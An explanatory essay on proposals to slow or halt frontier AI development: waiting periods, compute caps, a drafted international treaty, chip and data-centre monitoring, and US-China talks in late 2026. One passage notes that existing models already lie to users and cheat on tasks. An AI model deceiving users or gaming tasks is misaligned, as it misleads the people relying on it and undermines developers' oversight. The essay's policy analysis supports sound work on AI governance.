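Häggström considers the 14-day offer hardly worth discussing. After Amodei's first essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow down to about 50. After the second, he wrote that he should have said 85 rather than 50. Häggström wants development to stop. His main objection is that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without assurance that OpenAI and others will do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their rivals do.

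Amodei would deny that Anthropic is on such a course, since he believes AI can be built safely. But Häggström has a point even by Amodei's own standard, because Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days is about right and has adopted less than a quarter of that. Anthropic has accepted longer delays of other kinds. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a good part of its lead. That delay kept the model from customers, but Anthropic could still use it internally. A 60-day wait would stop Anthropic's own researchers from using its newest model while OpenAI's researchers kept using theirs, which is presumably why Amodei wants a law that applies to both companies.

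## Could governments enforce a limit on AI development?

In November 2026 Noah Smith used Vinge's argument to object to pacing AI development. He estimated that if AI progress ran at half its present speed, an intelligence explosion due in 2032 would come in about 2037, and one due in 2028 would come in about 2030. He grants that the extra years would have some value, since people could spend them with their families. But he thinks only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he doesn't believe people could arrange one.

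Smith also doubts that safety researchers could make an intelligence explosion safe. He argues that once one starts, AI will immediately outpace their work and the superintelligent system will determine its own alignment. He may be right, but that is a reason to finish the research before an explosion starts, and a delay would give researchers more time to do so.

### What a few years could buy

Suppose that making superintelligence safe takes ten years of research and an intelligence explosion is six years away. If AI development ran at half speed, the explosion would be twelve years away, and the researchers would finish two years before it.

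This assumes that safety research keeps its pace while AI development slows. But if researchers need advanced models to study, as advocates of racing argue, halving the pace of new models might halve the pace of safety research too. Researchers would then have done the same six years' worth of work by the time of the explosion, with or without the delay. Safety research would probably slow by less than half, because only some of it needs the newest models. Existing models already lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, so researchers would have plenty to work on.

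The delay also has to be long enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they plan for one lasting decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

The AI Futures Project partly agrees with Smith. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That more than triples the wait, counted from the scenario's publication in July 2026, so it is a much greater slowdown than the one Smith considered. The two sides disagree about whether governments could sustain such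 a slowdown for ten years and whether ten years would be enough to matter.

### Why chips are the easiest thing to control

Scher and colleagues accept much of Vinge's point about partial bans. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A limit therefore has to keep everyone else from getting what they need to build the system, and AI chips are the easiest part of that to control.

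Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. A country would find it very hard to replace this whole supply chain in secret, although China is building its own.

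Large data centres are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues measure their size by the number of H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A site with 100,000 can be detected from its size and electricity use. The researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

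After locating the chips, inspectors would need to check how they are being used. Training a model requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished one, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. Inspectors could also measure power use, or repeat a sample of the declared computations and check that the results match. Chips could eventually report on their own use, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop a version that a government could not secretly defeat.

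Governments have only a few of these tools at present.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them | In force in the United States, mainly against China |
| Limits on renting advanced chips in foreign data centres | Recently added by the United States |
| Reporting of large training runs | Required by the European Union above 10^25 operations |
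| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Voluntary, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| An international register of large chip clusters | Proposed |
| International inspection of data centres | Proposed |
| International checks on what chips are computing | Proposed, with immature technology |

(An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and developers count the operations in a training run to measure its size.)

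The United States uses its chip controls to stay ahead in AI development rather than to limit it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead. The controls show that a government can restrict the supply of chips, but they may also weaken that power over time. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

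### Slowing American developers first

A government could begin with the companies in its own territory. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that the United States could do this now with almost no preparation. They offer four options, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their compute on running models for customers.
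2. A minimum of perhaps 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research.
3. A rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would check.

The second option leaves at most 5 percent of a company's compute for developing more capable models. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check how they divided their compute. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, the option would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent assigned to it. A company could still call capability research "safety", but it would be giving the results to its rivals. The government would measure how capable the models were, partly with secret tests, and adjust the shares of compute if progress was still too fast.

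The nine-month rule is a longer version of the waiting period Amodei proposed. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. In the same model, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout. These delays are much shorter than Häggström's generous estimate of 12 to 18 months.

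Lifland and colleagues consider the fourth option the best in principle, because a company could go faster whenever it could show that doing so was safe. Their example of a limit is a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed at that limit would create an 11 percent risk over a year and a 45 percent risk over five years, so a real limit would have to be far lower. Nobody can measure risk that precisely. By December, Lifland was arguing that, for now, governments should instead cap the compute that companies use for AI research.

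A domestic limit seems to invite the result Vinge predicted. Lifland and colleagues reply that it would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer good methods to steal. This is plausible as long as Chinese developers depend on American ones. But a domestic limit can't stop China from catching up and pulling ahead, so they want it to become an international one.

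### Two designs for an international limit

*Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A, the international half of *AI 2040*, as an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together, so that each can take its time without worrying that the other is cutting corners. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describe roughly a decade of slower, open development. The group offers this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

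Scher and colleagues would go further and stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems. They have drafted a full treaty text, with these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
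| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Allowed only in a declared, monitored site |

The treaty's main limit is low enough that DeepSeek could not train its V3 model again. V3, which was close to the best model available in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Companies could also keep their data centres, but governments would have to register every large cluster within 120 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

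American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each monitored training run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. Both governments would also use their own spies and satellites. If they suspected a hidden site, the country concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

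A country that broke the rules could face closer monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its chips. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project, seize its hardware or bomb it, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. Scher and colleagues point to the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as a precedent.

These powers would work much better against small countries than against the United States and China, the two that matter most. The treaty's governing council would at first consist of only those two and would act only when both agreed, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. By contrast, an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it. A veto would alarm the other side and might lead it to leave the treaty. But neither could safely bomb the other's data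 centres, because both have nuclear weapons. The two would therefore comply mainly for fear of restarting the race.

### How long a compute limit lasts

A limit on compute gets weaker as people find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Other estimates for 2026 range from 1.5 to ten, so the table also shows a factor of six. The table starts with a model that needs 10^26 operations to train, a hundred times the treaty's limit.

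| Time since the limit began | Operations needed, at threefold a year | Operations needed, at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 3×10^25 | 2×10^25 |
| 3 years | 4×10^24 | 5×10^23 |
| 5 years | 4×10^23 | 1×10^22 |

If the compute needed to train a model of this ability fell threefold each year, a developer could legally train one, with the inspectors' approval, after a little over four years. If it fell sixfold each year, that would take about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

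The treaty's technical body could lower the limits, but it would then have to find smaller clusters, which are harder to detect. So Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. If the ban slowed software progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the limit of 10^24 would hold for about 11 years instead of four.

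A research ban is harder to enforce than a limit on chips because satellites can't detect research. The treaty would rely on criminal penalties, auditors inside sensitive organisations, and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on a completely different approach to AI. The limit on compute would probably help enforce the research ban, since a method that works only in large models is hard to discover without training one.

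The bigger problem is how much AI has changed since they wrote. In 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously help much with building superintelligence, so inspectors could let people run them freely. They warned that once AI could do a large part of AI research, governments would have to control how models are used as well as how they are trained, and that this might be impossible to check. METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace suggests that point is already close. A treaty signed now would probably need rules about what the best existing models may work on.

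### Hidden data centres and stolen models

A covert project would need far fewer chips after a few years of software progress. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster would need these times to train a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

| H100s in the hidden cluster | Could intelligence agencies find it? | Training time today | Training time after three years at threefold |
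|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 200 years | 7 years |
| 100 | With difficulty | 32 years | 14 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 3 years | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 | Probably | 4 months | 4 days |

Today, a government that wanted to train such a model in secret within a few months would need a site its rivals could probably find. Three years later, it could train the model in six weeks with 1,000 chips if it had learned the better methods. This would be a serious weakness in a treaty meant to last for decades.

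The calculation covers only the final training run. A covert project also needs chips for experiments and skilled people who keep quiet. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the project would depend on chips hidden beforehand, which would wear out. The Soviet Union did keep a huge weapons programme secret, but nobody was inspecting its laboratories.

The danger of a small hidden project also depends on what everyone else is doing. Under something like Plan A, open projects would keep advancing slowly with far more compute, so the hidden project might never overtake them. If everyone else halted completely, even slow progress would eventually put it ahead. A halt therefore needs better detection than a slowdown does, which somewhat supports Smith's view that a slowdown is possible and a halt isn't.

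Someone who steals a trained model avoids the compute limit, because copying its weights, the numbers that training produces, gives them the model without training it. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can take those back. Their limit on further training is meant to stop people from improving these models much, but 16 H100 chips, which anyone could own without registering them, would reach that limit in about ten weeks. It would be hard to stop a determined group from doing this.

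A limit would be easier to enforce if it took effect before developers had built a dangerous model, because there would be no model to steal. Otherwise, governments would have to guard every copy, and one leak could undo years of restraint.

### Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues think their treaty could work technically if governments adopted it soon, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, so adoption depends largely on how worried the two governments are.

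The US government does not seem worried enough. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called superintelligence, his preferred word for AI, "almost completely good". He said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it and would not allow anything that might "control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A treaty giving Chinese inspectors a veto over American training runs would be nearly the opposite of this policy. Some American politicians disagree. That month, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

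China's president, Xi Jinping, sounds more cautious. At the same summit, he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency. But he has not proposed a limit on how capable AI may become. He also encourages countries to share open-source AI, which would be hard to combine with a treaty that depends on controlling who has which model.

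The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. Their officials discussed it during trade talks in September, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Trump and Xi then met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did agree to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

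After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The promise is a small concession, since neither country has to give up a weapon or a model. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, the details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the meeting.

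None of this limits AI development, but it resembles the early steps of the plan that Scher and colleagues propose, which begins with confidence-building measures and restricts training only later. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union also developed over many years. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. If their governments took three years to get from a warning channel to a treaty, and software kept improving threefold a year, inspectors would have to find clusters one twenty-seventh the size of those they would need to find today.
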